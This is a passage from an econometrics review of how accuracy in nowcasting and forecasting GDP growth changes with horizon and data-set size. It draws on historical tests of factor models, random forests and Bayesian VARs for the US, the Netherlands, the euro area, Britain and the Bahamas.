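Here the nowcaster does worse than the forecaster, who doesn't see the irrelevant series jump and so doesn't react to it. This advantage lasts one period. In the next period, the models with autoregressive forecasts of the selected predictors have MSFEs of 2.6, 3.4 and 3.9.

With tests at the 10% level, the routine kept about 12% of the irrelevant variables, but about a third of the extra squared error remained. The irrelevant variables that pass by chance have the largest accidental coefficients, so they add the most error when they shift. The formula used to calculate the results for tested models doesn't account for this, because it averages the MSFEs with and without x₂, weighted by how often the test keeps x₂. It therefore overstates how much testing helps.

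Whether a loose test helps therefore depends on which variables will shift. If the relevant ones do, keeping extra variables does little harm and can help, but if only irrelevant ones do, each extra variable can make the forecast worse. Castle, Doornik and Hendry got the best overall results after a break by averaging two forecasts. One used the selected predictors, with each predictor forecast by an autoregression, and the other applied Cardt to the target alone. Over the three periods after a break began in all the predictors, the averaged forecast had an MSFE 42% below that of the autoregression for the target, compared with 35% below for the predictor-based forecast alone. When only irrelevant predictors shifted, the averaged forecast's MSFE was 20% above the autoregression's, compared with 68% above for the predictor-based forecast.

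## Historical tests of growth forecasts at successive horizons

To test a method on real data, economists give the model only the data available on a chosen date, repeat this for many past quarters, and compare its estimates with the GDP figures published later. If they change the horizon but keep the model and data set the same, the results show how quickly current data become less useful as the horizon lengthens. Unlike a simulation, such a test is limited to the recessions that actually happened.

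### How errors fall during the quarter

Giannone and colleagues tested their model of about 200 monthly series in pseudo-real time for every quarter from 1995 to 2004, using figures collected in March 2005. They grouped the releases into 15 blocks a month and updated the nowcast after each block.

In the first month of a quarter, the nowcasts had a higher mean squared forecast error than a forecast of constant growth. Nearly all the figures released that month describe the previous quarter, and the industrial production release made the nowcasts worse on average. The next block of releases, which included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, was the first with any data on the current month, and it reversed that loss of accuracy. The nowcasts became more accurate than the constant-growth forecast only after the employment report early in the second month, which contained the first hard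 data on the quarter. They improved steadily from then on.

Industrial production added nothing later in the quarter either, because earlier releases had already supplied the same information. It did cause the largest revision in Bańbura and colleagues' account of late 2008, but a release can move an estimate a long way in one unusual quarter and still make no difference to accuracy on average.

Liebermann (2010), in *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP*, repeated the test with real vintages. The data set had 59 series as they stood on each day from October 2000 to June 2010, and the target was BEA's second estimate of GDP growth. Liebermann averaged the nowcasts of many versions of the model, with between one and 15 factors. The MSFE of this average fell from its value on the first day of the quarter to 71% of that value by the end of the first month, 56% by the end of the second and 42% by the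 end of the third.

To see how much of the improvement came from data on the quarter itself, Liebermann also made nowcasts that ignored those data. The two sets were identical until the first surveys arrived in the middle of the first month. After that, the restricted nowcasts were less accurate than the full ones. By the end of the second month, every series for the previous quarter was complete, so only revisions could still change the restricted nowcasts. These hardly improved any further, while the full nowcasts kept improving. Since both sets used the same model, dates and vintages, the growing gap measures how much same-quarter data improved accuracy.

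### Up to four quarters ahead

Both American studies also forecast with the model by projecting its factors forward. Kant, Pick and de Winter (2024), in *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods*, ran a similar pseudo-real-time test on 83 monthly series for the Dutch economy, but only up to two quarters ahead. The table gives the RMSFE of the factor models in all three studies, divided by the RMSFE of a constant-growth forecast. A value below 1 means the factor model was more accurate.

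| Test | Date of estimate | Current quarter | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1995–2004 | Early in second month | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| US, 2000–2010 | Towards middle of second month | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| US, 2000–2010 | End of third month | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Netherlands, 1992–2018 | End of second month | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.02 | – | – |
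| Netherlands, 1992–2018 | End of third month | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.01 | – | – |

In every row the model does best in the current quarter, and by three or four quarters ahead it is no more than 2% better than a forecast of constant growth. The current-quarter gain is 5% in one of the first two rows and 29% in the other, even though both use the same kind of model at nearly the same point in the quarter. Liebermann's sample included the deep recession of 2007–2009, which probably explains much of the difference.

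The two rows for 2000–2010 also show how about seven weeks of new data changed forecast errors at each horizon. The nowcast's MSFE relative to an autoregression fell from 0.54 to 0.35. One quarter ahead it fell about as much, from 0.89 to 0.69, partly because growth late in one quarter also counts towards growth in the next. Two quarters ahead it fell from 0.90 to 0.83, and beyond that it barely changed.

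Liebermann also reports results for the version of the model that turned out best at each horizon. Even four quarters ahead, that version's MSFE was 14% below the autoregression's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and no forecaster could have known in advance which version to pick. According to Liebermann, other researchers had applied the same framework to the euro area, Norway, Ireland and Germany, and those who tested forecasts as well as nowcasts found a similar decline.

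### A Dutch exception: the random forest

Kant and colleagues compared the factor model with six other methods that used the same 83 series. The random forest was the most successful on average. It combines many regression trees. Each tree sorts past quarters into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exports grew by more than 1%, and predicts the average growth of the group that matches the current data. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns, so the forest averages the predictions of 400 trees, each grown from a random selection of quarters and predictors.

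The next table shows the RMSFE relative to constant growth for estimates made in the third month of a quarter. The last column is for backcasts, made in the second month after the quarter ended.

| Method | 2 quarters ahead | 1 quarter ahead | Current quarter | Backcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Lasso | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
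| Equal-weight average of the methods | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The factor model and the lasso follow the usual pattern, with large gains at short horizons and none further ahead. The random forest, however, lowered the MSFE by 23% in the current quarter and by 15% two quarters ahead. It also beat a constant-growth forecast two quarters ahead in each of the three periods that Kant and colleagues examined, by 8% before the financial crisis, 9% during it and 3% afterwards.

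This is evidence that a large data set can help beyond the current quarter. It also suggests that some of the failure of linear models at longer horizons comes from the models rather than from a lack of information in the data. But the forest was the best of several methods, and choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates how well a forecaster would have done. For forecasts made two months earlier, in the first month of the quarter, the forest's gain two quarters ahead was only 3%.

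Kant and colleagues also tried estimating the weights for combining the methods, by regressing past growth on the forecasts. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts made early in the quarter, the weighted combination had an RMSFE 13% above that of constant growth, while the equal-weight average was 2% below it. Estimating the weights helped only in the last backcast. Estimating coefficients can therefore reduce accuracy when combining forecasts too.

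### The St. Louis Fed's model

McCracken, Owyang and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Real-Time Forecasting and Scenario Analysis using a Large Mixed-Frequency Bayesian VAR*, used one Bayesian VAR to forecast GDP growth in the current quarter and four quarters ahead. Each monthly series enters the model as three quarterly ones. The large version has 37 variables, from 12 monthly series and GDP, and the small version has 16, from five monthly series and GDP. They used real data vintages and scored the forecasts against the advance estimate of GDP.

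Nowcasts made early in the quarter performed poorly over 1985–2011. The table gives the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) of nowcasts made just after the monthly employment report, in percentage points of annualised growth.

| Model | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 2.01 | 1.87 |
| Small VAR | 1.87 | 1.93 |
| Large VAR | 2.22 | 1.89 |

In the second month, neither VAR beat an autoregression, although both had data on the quarter in progress. Giannone and colleagues' model had also only just become more accurate than a constant-growth forecast at that point. By the third month, a direct regression on the same five monthly series had an RMSFE of 1.55, against 1.85 for the autoregression. Both VARs did better in a second test covering 1992–2017, where the small one was competitive with professional forecasters for much of the quarter.

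Four quarters ahead, the small VAR was about as accurate as the autoregression and sometimes slightly better. The large VAR was considerably worse than either. The difference between the two VARs was statistically significant, but most of the other differences at this horizon were not. When McCracken and colleagues added only the financial series to the small model, its four-quarter forecasts became much less accurate. Adding the other real series made little difference. This is disappointing because share prices and interest rates ought to be among the more forward-looking predictors.

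McCracken and colleagues also scored the probabilities that each VAR assigned across the whole range of outcomes, using a measure that penalises a forecast for putting probability far from the eventual figure. The large VAR beat the small one on this measure at both horizons. For growth a year ahead, the extra variables therefore made the central forecast worse but the description of uncertainty better, so someone who wants the odds of a recession could reasonably prefer a different model from someone who wants a single number. The VARs also did relatively well at forecasting some other series a year ahead, including industrial production.

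### Eight quarters ahead with 109 series

In the same study that compared the biases of factor models and autoregressions, Castle and colleagues used 109 quarterly American series to forecast growth one, four and eight quarters ahead. They used direct regressions, and their forecasts covered 2000 to mid-2011.

Their automatic routine could choose from four lags of every series, or four lags of every principal component, as well as past GDP growth. That made 441 candidates for 150 observations, not counting the extra terms they added to catch outliers and shifts. They also tried an alternative with no selection, which always used the first four principal components. The results below are RMSFEs in percentage points of quarterly growth, from models estimated once on data up to the end of 1999.

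| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected factors | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Selected variables | 1.36 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| First four factors | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Autoregression | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Latest growth rate repeated | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

Forecasts using selected factors were more accurate than those using selected variables one quarter ahead, but less accurate four and eight quarters ahead. Castle and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that factor models suit nowcasting and very short-term forecasting, while individual variables work better further ahead.

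The test offers little support for the claim about nowcasting. All the predictors are lagged, so the newest data in a one-quarter forecast come from the quarter before the target. A nowcaster in the third month of the target quarter would have had two more months of figures than these models used.

The ranking one quarter ahead also depends on whether the sample includes the crisis. From 2000 to 2006, selected variables beat selected factors at every horizon, with an RMSFE of 0.75 against 0.91 one quarter ahead. From 2007, the one-quarter RMSFE for selected variables jumped to 1.86. Much of that came from models that included the monetary base, which had suddenly doubled. A human forecaster would probably have allowed for this.

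Over the full period, the autoregression beat both kinds of selected model at every horizon. Overfitting is a likely reason. With the looser selection rule, the factor model for four quarters ahead kept 35 regressors and fitted the past with a typical error of 0.33 points, but the selected-factor forecasts for that horizon had a typical error of 1.21 points. The model with four fixed factors fitted the past less closely, with a typical error of 0.69 points, but its forecasts were more accurate, with a typical error of 0.82 points.

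The four fixed factors summarise all 109 series in four numbers, so they involve little estimation error. Over the full period they roughly matched the autoregression at every horizon, but the results are very different when the period is split. The next table shows their RMSFE divided by the autoregression's.

| Period | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
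| 2007–2011 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole period | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Using four factors made the forecasts less accurate in the calm years, especially at longer horizons. The factors improved the forecasts in the crisis years, and the improvement did not shrink as the horizon lengthened. This suggests that current data can be useful beyond a quarter or two, since otherwise the improvement in the second row should have nearly disappeared by eight quarters.

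That row is limited evidence because it covers only 18 quarters, and forecasts eight quarters ahead overlap so much that 18 of them contain little more than two separate periods. The factor figures also seem to average forecasts with and without intercept correction, while the autoregression had no correction. Castle and colleagues found that correction improved the factor forecasts of growth in these years, so some of their advantage may come from the correction rather than the 109 series.

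The comparison also depends on the error measure. Averaged over the three horizons, the two methods' RMSFEs were almost equal, at 0.81, but the typical absolute error was 0.63 for the four factors and 0.55 for the autoregression. The autoregression was closer in most quarters, but the factors nearly matched its RMSFE because their errors were smaller in the worst quarters.

The four factors did much better at forecasting the level of GDP. Their RMSFE was 26% below the autoregression's at four quarters and 37% below it at eight. It was lower even at eight quarters in 2000–2006, when their growth forecasts were worse. An error in the level is the sum of the growth errors up to that point, so the factor model's growth errors must have cancelled out more, while the autoregression's more often had the same sign. The caveat about intercept correction matters more here. For the level of GDP in 2007–2011,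 correction roughly halved the RMSFE of the models Castle and colleagues tried it on, a far larger difference than the choice between factors and variables made. In 2008 and 2009, uncorrected forecasts kept moving back towards the old path of output, and the correction lowered them to the actual level.

### Most of the gain comes from recessions

Kant and colleagues divided their 108 Dutch quarters into 22 of recession, 29 of moderate growth and 57 of expansion, so their results can be used to work out in which phases of the economy a nowcasting model has its advantage. These are the RMSFEs relative to constant growth for nowcasts made in the third month.

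| State of the economy | Factor model | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Moderate growth | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Expansion | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

Recessions made up a fifth of the quarters but about two thirds of the squared error from predicting average growth every time. The factor model's entire gain over that benchmark came from recessions. In the other 86 quarters, taken together, its MSFE was about 17% higher than the benchmark's. Recessions accounted for around four fifths of the random forest's net gain.

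Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, found the same thing for the original version of the New York Fed's model. Its creators had published weekly nowcasts since 2016 and reconstructed earlier ones back to 2002. Siliverstovs compared these nowcasts with a constant-growth forecast from 20 weeks before the advance GDP estimate, a few weeks before the quarter began, up to the week of the release. The table gives the model's MSFE divided by that of the constant-growth forecast, with errors measured against the advance estimate.

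| Weeks before release | Expansions, 2002–2019 | Recession of 2007–2009 | All quarters, 2002–2019 | All quarters to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| 15 | 1.55 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Ten weeks before the release, when the quarter was about half over, the model appeared to cut the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by a third compared with a forecast of constant growth. That average combines an MSFE that was 35% higher in 65 quarters of expansion with one that was 81% lower in seven quarters of recession. In expansions, the model did as well as the constant-growth forecast only in the last few weeks before the release.

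Siliverstovs calls recessions "the breadwinner for forecasters" and cites similar results from other work. Chauvet and Potter found in 2013 that a simple autoregression matched much more sophisticated models of the American economy during expansions. In an earlier study, Siliverstovs found that a regression on several monthly indicators reduced RMSFE by up to 22%, mainly because of a few recession quarters in which the reduction reached almost 60%. With Wochner, he extended the comparison to more than 200 American series and found the same difference between recessions and expansions.

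Scores for recessions alone can mislead, because choosing quarters by their outcome favours pessimistic forecasts. Someone who predicted a slump every quarter would beat a forecast of constant growth in every recession. Near the release date, the New York model did very well in the recession without doing worse in expansions, which is stronger evidence of skill. Ten weeks earlier, it is less clear how much of the recession score reflects skill.

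The gains matter even though they come from so few quarters. Those are the quarters in which a central bank most needs to know what is going on, and nobody can tell in advance when to switch from a constant-growth forecast to a model. But because the gains are so concentrated, the average gain of a third is not the improvement to expect next quarter.

Results for the recession also differed by horizon. During 2007, none of the models in Liebermann's test predicted a recession. The factor model's forecasts fell gradually as conditions worsened, but turned negative only once the collapse of late 2008 was under way. Its nowcasts, however, captured the steep falls in the last quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. The autoregression's nowcast did not turn negative until the first quarter of 2009, and it then badly underestimated growth in the second quarter. Roughly as the theory of location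 shifts predicts, a large data set was most valuable when average growth had just shifted and evidence of the shift was already coming in.

The pandemic was an extreme example of this. The first two quarters of 2020 account for about 82% of the squared error of constant growth since 2002. The second quarter alone moved the model ahead of constant growth in the ranking 20 weeks ahead, although the model's earliest nowcasts for that quarter gave no sign of a severe recession. If output falls at an annual rate of 32%, a forecast of 1% growth is almost as wrong as one of 2.5%, but its squared error is about 100 points lower. That is more than twice the total of about 46 points by which the model had fallen behind constant growth over the previous 72 quarters.

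With those two quarters included, the model even seems to get worse as the release approaches, from 0.15 at ten weeks to 0.31 at the end. This is again due to the second quarter of 2020, for which the nowcasts happened to be very close to the eventual figure from twelve to seven weeks before its release and then moved away.

### Revised data and the choice of benchmark

To check whether pseudo-real-time tests make nowcasts look too accurate, Liebermann ran the same model on revised data and on the data vintages available at the time. Revised predictors gave smaller errors on average when predicting revised GDP. When predicting BEA's second estimate, they helped only early in the quarter, and the original vintages gave smaller errors from the start of the third month.

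This makes sense if statisticians use many of the same early figures to compile the early GDP estimates. The original data then contain some of the same errors as those estimates, which helps a model predict the estimates. Revised data therefore help most when the outcome is also a revised figure, as in the Dutch test. However, the contrast between horizons doesn't depend on using revised data. Liebermann's main results use real vintages throughout and still show one of the steepest declines.

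The GDP estimate used as the outcome can also change which of two closely matched forecasts looks more accurate. In expansions, Siliverstovs found that the New York model's final nowcasts had a mean squared forecast error 9% below that of a constant-growth forecast when he used the advance estimate, but 4% above it with the third estimate and 7% above it with the figures available in September 2020. For the second quarter of 2008, Liebermann's model gave a nowcast near zero, which looked much too low when BEA put growth at 3.2%, but BEA later cut that figure to 0.6%.

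The hardest benchmark to beat depends on the state of the economy. In Siliverstovs's sample up to 2019, an autoregression had a lower mean squared forecast error (MSFE) than a constant-growth forecast overall, by about 13% at the shorter horizons, but its MSFE was up to 19% higher in expansions. Comparing a sophisticated model only with an autoregression will therefore make it look better in normal times than comparing it with a constant-growth forecast would.

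At longer horizons, a poor benchmark can produce a spurious gain. In Castle and colleagues' test, repeating the latest growth rate was nearly as accurate as an autoregression one quarter ahead, but much less accurate after that. Compared with repeating the latest rate, the four factors lowered the RMSFE by 2% at one quarter and by 22% at both four and eight quarters, which would suggest that a large data set helps more further ahead. Compared with the autoregression, the same forecasts lowered it by 2% at four quarters and by less than 1% at eight.

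## Historical tests of how many variables a nowcast needs

A nowcast may be accurate because it uses many series, or because the series it uses already cover the current quarter. Most of the tests at successive horizons kept the data set the same and changed the date, so they measured the value of newer data. To measure what extra series add, researchers have to compare smaller and larger data sets at the same date.

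### One early survey against many late series

Suppose growth depends on a factor with a variance of 1 that keeps 0.6 of its value each quarter. Even if a nowcaster had enough series to know the previous quarter's factor exactly, the shock since then would leave 64% of the current factor's variance unexplained. A single survey of the current quarter, containing as much noise as signal, would leave only 50%. Three such surveys with independent noise would leave 25%, and nine would leave 10%. In this example, one survey of the current quarter is more useful than any number of series for the previous quarter, and each additional survey helps less than the one before.

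Daily and weekly data are timely, but they did little to reduce uncertainty about GDP growth in a 2011 model by Bańbura and colleagues. The model's 24 series include five daily ones (share prices, the oil price, an exchange rate and two interest rates) and two weekly ones (new claims for unemployment benefit and a consumer survey). The researchers calculated how much each release reduced the model's uncertainty, and found that the monthly employment report reduced it most, followed by industrial production. They suspect that the benefit claims are too noisy. The financial data moved the nowcast a good deal, but in both directions. The calculation measures what each release contributes within one model, which is not exactly how much accuracy the model would lose without it.

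In 2008 Andreou, Ghysels and Kourtellos found that financial data improve nowcasts. But they converted the monthly series to quarterly ones and gave them the same publication delay as GDP, as Bańbura and colleagues point out. Share prices may therefore have improved the nowcasts by supplying information that surveys would already have provided.

A later test found financial data more useful. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Nowcasting Tail Risks to Economic Activity with Many Indicators*, made nowcasts of American growth at 15 weekly dates per quarter for 1985 to 2019, using original vintages for the series that statisticians revise most. They began with six indicators: employment, industrial production, retail sales, housing starts, the ISM manufacturing survey and benefit claims. Then they added share prices, two interest-rate spreads and the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions.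 These four additions improved both the central nowcast and the nowcast of very low growth, defined as the rate that growth should fall below only one time in 20. Bańbura and colleagues' data set had no credit spread or index of financial conditions, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Carriero and colleagues also tried six more weekly series, including steel production, electricity output and rail freight. On average, these made little difference to the accuracy of the nowcasts, although they might help more once their histories are longer. In early 2020, the weekly data lowered the nowcasts for the first quarter as the pandemic spread, but most nowcasts remained above the first official figure.

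### When extra series blur the factor

Extra series can also make a factor estimate worse, as Boivin and Ng showed in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?* (2006). Averaging many series cancels their individual noise but not the noise they share.

This example adds six sub-indices of the first survey to the three surveys above. All six come from the same companies on the same day, so we assume they repeat the first survey's noise exactly. The nowcaster estimates the factor with the first principal component of the data.

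| Data for the current quarter | Share of the factor's variance still unexplained |
|---|---|
| One survey | 50% |
| Three independent surveys | 25% |
| The same three plus six copies of the first | 43% |
| Nine independent surveys | 10% |

The copies remove most of the benefit of having three surveys, because the principal component gives nearly all the weight to the group of seven. Someone who knew about the duplication would count the seven as one survey, which would bring the uncertainty back to 25%. A Kalman filter that assumes independent noise would wrongly treat the nine series as nine separate measurements and give an uncertainty of 10%.

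Rünstler (2016), in *On the design of data sets for forecasting with dynamic factor models*, adapted one of Boivin and Ng's simulations to measure the effect on forecasts. The simulation has 100 series that reflect a single factor to different degrees. The target has a variance of 1, so ignoring the data gives an RMSFE of 1, and knowing the factor exactly would give 0.66. The selected sets contain the series that did best in the first half of each simulated sample, and the forecast errors are from the second half.

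| Correlation between the series' noise | RMSFE, all 100 series | RMSFE, selected series | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 10 |

In Rünstler's European data, the average correlation is slightly below 0.2, so the problem is realistic. It is worst when many series contain little information about the factor. In that case, with a correlation of 0.3, using all 100 series gave an RMSFE of 0.94, while using about seven selected series gave 0.79.

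The benefit of selection largely disappeared in forecasts one period ahead unless the factor was very persistent, as the theory for a stable economy implies. When the factor kept half its value each period, selection lowered the RMSFE from 0.82 to 0.74 for the nowcast but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for the forecast.

Another remedy is to keep all the series and add a second factor to absorb the shared noise. In one version of the simulation, a statistical criterion detected the noise and added this factor, and all 100 series then did as well as the selected ones. In another version, the criterion usually missed the noise, and the full set still did worse. The New York Fed's separate factor for surveys may offer similar protection, since it can capture common movements in the surveys that would otherwise affect the global factor.

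### Fifteen series or seventy

Rünstler then applied the method to GDP growth in the euro area, Germany and France, with about 70 monthly series for each. Rünstler estimated the model on all the series, removed the one with the lowest weight in the nowcast, and repeated this until few were left, making all the choices with data only up to 2000. The table gives the RMSFE of the nowcasts relative to a forecast of average growth, from a pseudo-real-time test that leaves out 2008 and 2009.

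| Economy and period | All, about 70 | 50 series | 30 series | 15 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2001–2007 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Euro area, 2010–2014 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Germany, 2001–2007 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Germany, 2010–2014 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| France, 2001–2007 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| France, 2010–2014 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

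Removing the 20 or so series with the least weight never raised the error in these six rows. Cutting the data set to 15 series lowered the error a lot in the euro area, a little in Germany and not reliably in France. The periods are short (28 and 18 quarters) and Rünstler didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the German and French results could easily be due to chance.

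In the euro area, nowcasts for 2001–2007 that used all the series had a slightly larger error than forecasts made a quarter earlier, about 0.29 percentage points against 0.27, even though more recent data should improve an estimate. With 15 series the nowcast error fell to 0.26, which suggests that the extra series had made the nowcasts worse. For next-quarter forecasts, however, small sets did slightly worse than the full one. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which extra series help nowcasts more than forecasts.

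Timeliness partly explains which series were kept. The weights account for publication delays, and in the euro area the three series with the largest weights all came from the survey of manufacturers: export orders, total orders and overall confidence. The best industrial production series, which came out a month later than the surveys, ranked only 17th.

DG Trésor's *Improved GDP nowcasting using large datasets* (2020) reported more favourable results for large data sets. The French Treasury used over a thousand series, many of them survey answers for individual industries, and found that random forests and factor models predicted GDP better than some traditional models early in the quarter. The gains were largest before the first hard data arrived, which makes sense if noisy survey answers are the only evidence about the quarter so far. But the comparison changed the method as well as the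 data, so some of the gain may come from the random forest. The approach also relied on selecting variables first. Earlier work on French GDP by Barhoumi, Darné and Ferrara, which Rünstler cites, found that a small set of aggregate indicators beat a large set with many industry-level ones.

Using revised data may also bias tests of this kind. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, compared VARs with 3, 6 and 11 variables, with and without five principal components from the rest of a large data set. The models forecast inflation, interest rates and unemployment one, three and 12 months ahead, so the results are only indirect evidence about GDP nowcasts. No model size was best throughout. In the euro area, the smallest model with fixed coefficients was best one month ahead on revised data. On the original vintages it came second to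 last, and the largest model with components and drifting coefficients was best for most of the test. In the United States, models with the extra components ranked lowest one and three months ahead on both kinds of data. One possible reason for the European result is that the European vintages had more gaps, which a large data set helps to fill.

### Sixty British indicators in calm years and in a crisis

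Rünstler left out the financial crisis, when nowcasting models had most of their advantage. In their 2013 overview, Castle and colleagues tested British nowcasts separately on eight calm quarters and eight crisis quarters. Their benchmark used only the official GDP estimates published so far. The larger model could also include any of 60 monthly indicators, each entered as three quarterly series, giving 180 candidates before lags. An automatic routine selected the variables at the 1% significance level. One version used only the months already published, and another first forecast the missing months. The figures for the larger model are its RMSFE divided by the benchmark's.

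| Period and model | Second month | Third month | One month after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000: benchmark, in points | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Indicators, published months only | 1.18 | 1.87 | 1.31 |
| Indicators, missing months forecast | 1.44 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| 2008–2009: benchmark, in points | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Indicators, published months only | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Indicators, missing months forecast | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

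In the calm years, the indicators made every nowcast worse by this measure. The benchmark had become a constant growth rate, while the larger equations kept about ten terms each, estimated from as few as 24 quarters of data. By Hendry's approximation, estimating ten coefficients from 24 observations adds about 19% to the RMSFE, so estimation error alone could account for much of the loss in accuracy.

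But the losses were at most about 0.35 percentage points, while the gains in the crisis ranged from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. A nowcaster who cares about squared errors would accept that trade even if crises were fairly rare. By the last date, the first official estimate had already been published, but the indicators still improved on it. Official statisticians initially missed the start of the recession in the second quarter of 2008. By the second month of that quarter, a third version of the model, which filled the gaps by repeating each indicator's latest value, showed output falling.

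This test can't separate the effect of having more indicators from the effect of having timelier ones, because the benchmark had no other data on the quarter in progress. The selections suggest that the number of indicators mattered less than their timeliness. During the crisis, the routine consistently chose only one indicator, the number of people claiming unemployment benefit. When Castle and colleagues added the 60 indicators to the benchmark one at a time, three improved it at every date in both periods: consumer confidence, American payrolls and a housing survey. With any of the three, the model detected the recession a quarter earlier than the benchmark at almost every date. But nobody could have known in advance which three to pick, and all 60 had already done well in earlier studies of GDP.

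### Internet searches and satellite images

The Bahamas is a good place to try unconventional data because official figures are late (the 2024 GDP figures were at least eight months overdue) and much of the economy is tourism, which uses lights at night that satellites can detect. Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca (2026) collected 359 series for *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas*. Of these, 141 measure Google searches or the brightness of places such as hotels, airports, ports and shopping centres in satellite images. Both are available for the current month, whereas data on tourist arrivals come a month late.

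Saboin and colleagues used a selection routine to generate sets of 5 to 100 variables. They kept the 28 sets that beat a model based on all the series, and most of these had 35 to 58 variables. They combined the sets with 11 estimation methods and various ways of preparing the data, producing more than 1,800 nowcasts at each date. After they dropped the worse half, the average RMSFE was 0.72 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for a set of 17 indicators chosen by experts.

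The comparison favors the large sets because Saboin and colleagues identified the worse half from the same nine quarters, from 2022 to 2024, on which they then scored the rest. The expert set's 1.01, by contrast, is the average of all ten reported results, including two above 1.7. Its five best results average about 0.67, slightly better than the large sets' 0.72. Within the dynamic factor model alone, most of the larger sets beat the 17 indicators, so the extra data may still have some value, but nine quarters are too few to be sure.

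The test also doesn't show what searches or satellite images add to standard indicators, because the expert set already contains one series of each kind. Saboin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of five South American countries, in which such data improved nowcasts where official statistics were especially limited and helped less elsewhere. They also describe a study of Peru in which Tenorio and Perez added measures of sentiment from news text. Machine learning models cut errors by 20–25%, with larger gains in uncertain periods, but the benchmarks used different methods as well as different data. A cleaner test would run the same model on the same dates with and without the new source.

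### Reasons for a large set, and for a small one

Many people who run large models would not be troubled by a test in which 15 series do as well as 70. Bańbura and colleagues mainly want to interpret the releases that markets and policymakers discuss, and a model can calculate news only for the series it includes. But covering the main releases doesn't take hundreds of series. Their data set has 24, most of which Bloomberg marks as market-moving.

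A larger set of variables also protects a nowcast against missing data. In the example with independent surveys, losing one of three raises the unexplained share of the factor from 25% to 33%, while losing one of nine raises it only from 10% to 11%. After a government shutdown like the one in 2025, this protection could matter more than a slightly lower average error. It is weaker if one agency produces most of the series, since they may all go missing together.

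Rünstler points out that most earlier studies reporting gains from selection had chosen the variables with hindsight, using the same quarters on which they tested the forecasts. Rünstler also tested a rival method, least angle regression, which adds series one by one according to how much each explains that the others don't. For Germany, its ten best series lowered the nowcast error by 9% in the years used to choose them, but raised it by 3% and 9% in the two later periods. Keeping every series avoids this mistake, although someone still has to decide what goes into the data set.

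Supporters of small models can reply that a few broad indicators already contain most of the common movement in the data. In earlier work, Carriero and colleagues found that a model with five monthly indicators did as well as versions with additional leading indicators. A small set also makes it easier to test the model on original data vintages and to find the series responsible when a nowcast goes wrong.

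## Historical tests in which many variables improved longer forecasts

The best-known test that contradicts the usual pattern is in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (Stock and Watson, 2002), where a large data set improved forecasts of the American economy as far as two years ahead. Stock and Watson reduced 215 monthly series to a few estimated factors, also called diffusion indexes, then used direct regressions to forecast four measures of activity and four of prices. The forecasts covered 1970 to 1998 and used revised data.

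The table gives the MSFE for the activity measures divided by that of an autoregression. The number of factors (up to four) and the lags were chosen using a statistical criterion. The rival forecasts used 11 leading indicators that had done well in earlier research, including building permits and the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates).

| Target | Factors, 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | Leading indicators, 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
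|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Personal income | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Employment | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

For every target except sales, the factors helped at least as much at 24 months as at six. This contradicts both the claim that extra variables help less further ahead and the stronger claim that they don't help at all. But the test didn't include nowcasts, so it can't show how these gains compare with those at horizon zero. The leading indicators followed the usual pattern, clearly improving forecasts at six months but making them worse at 24. A three-variable VAR was about as accurate as the autoregression throughout.

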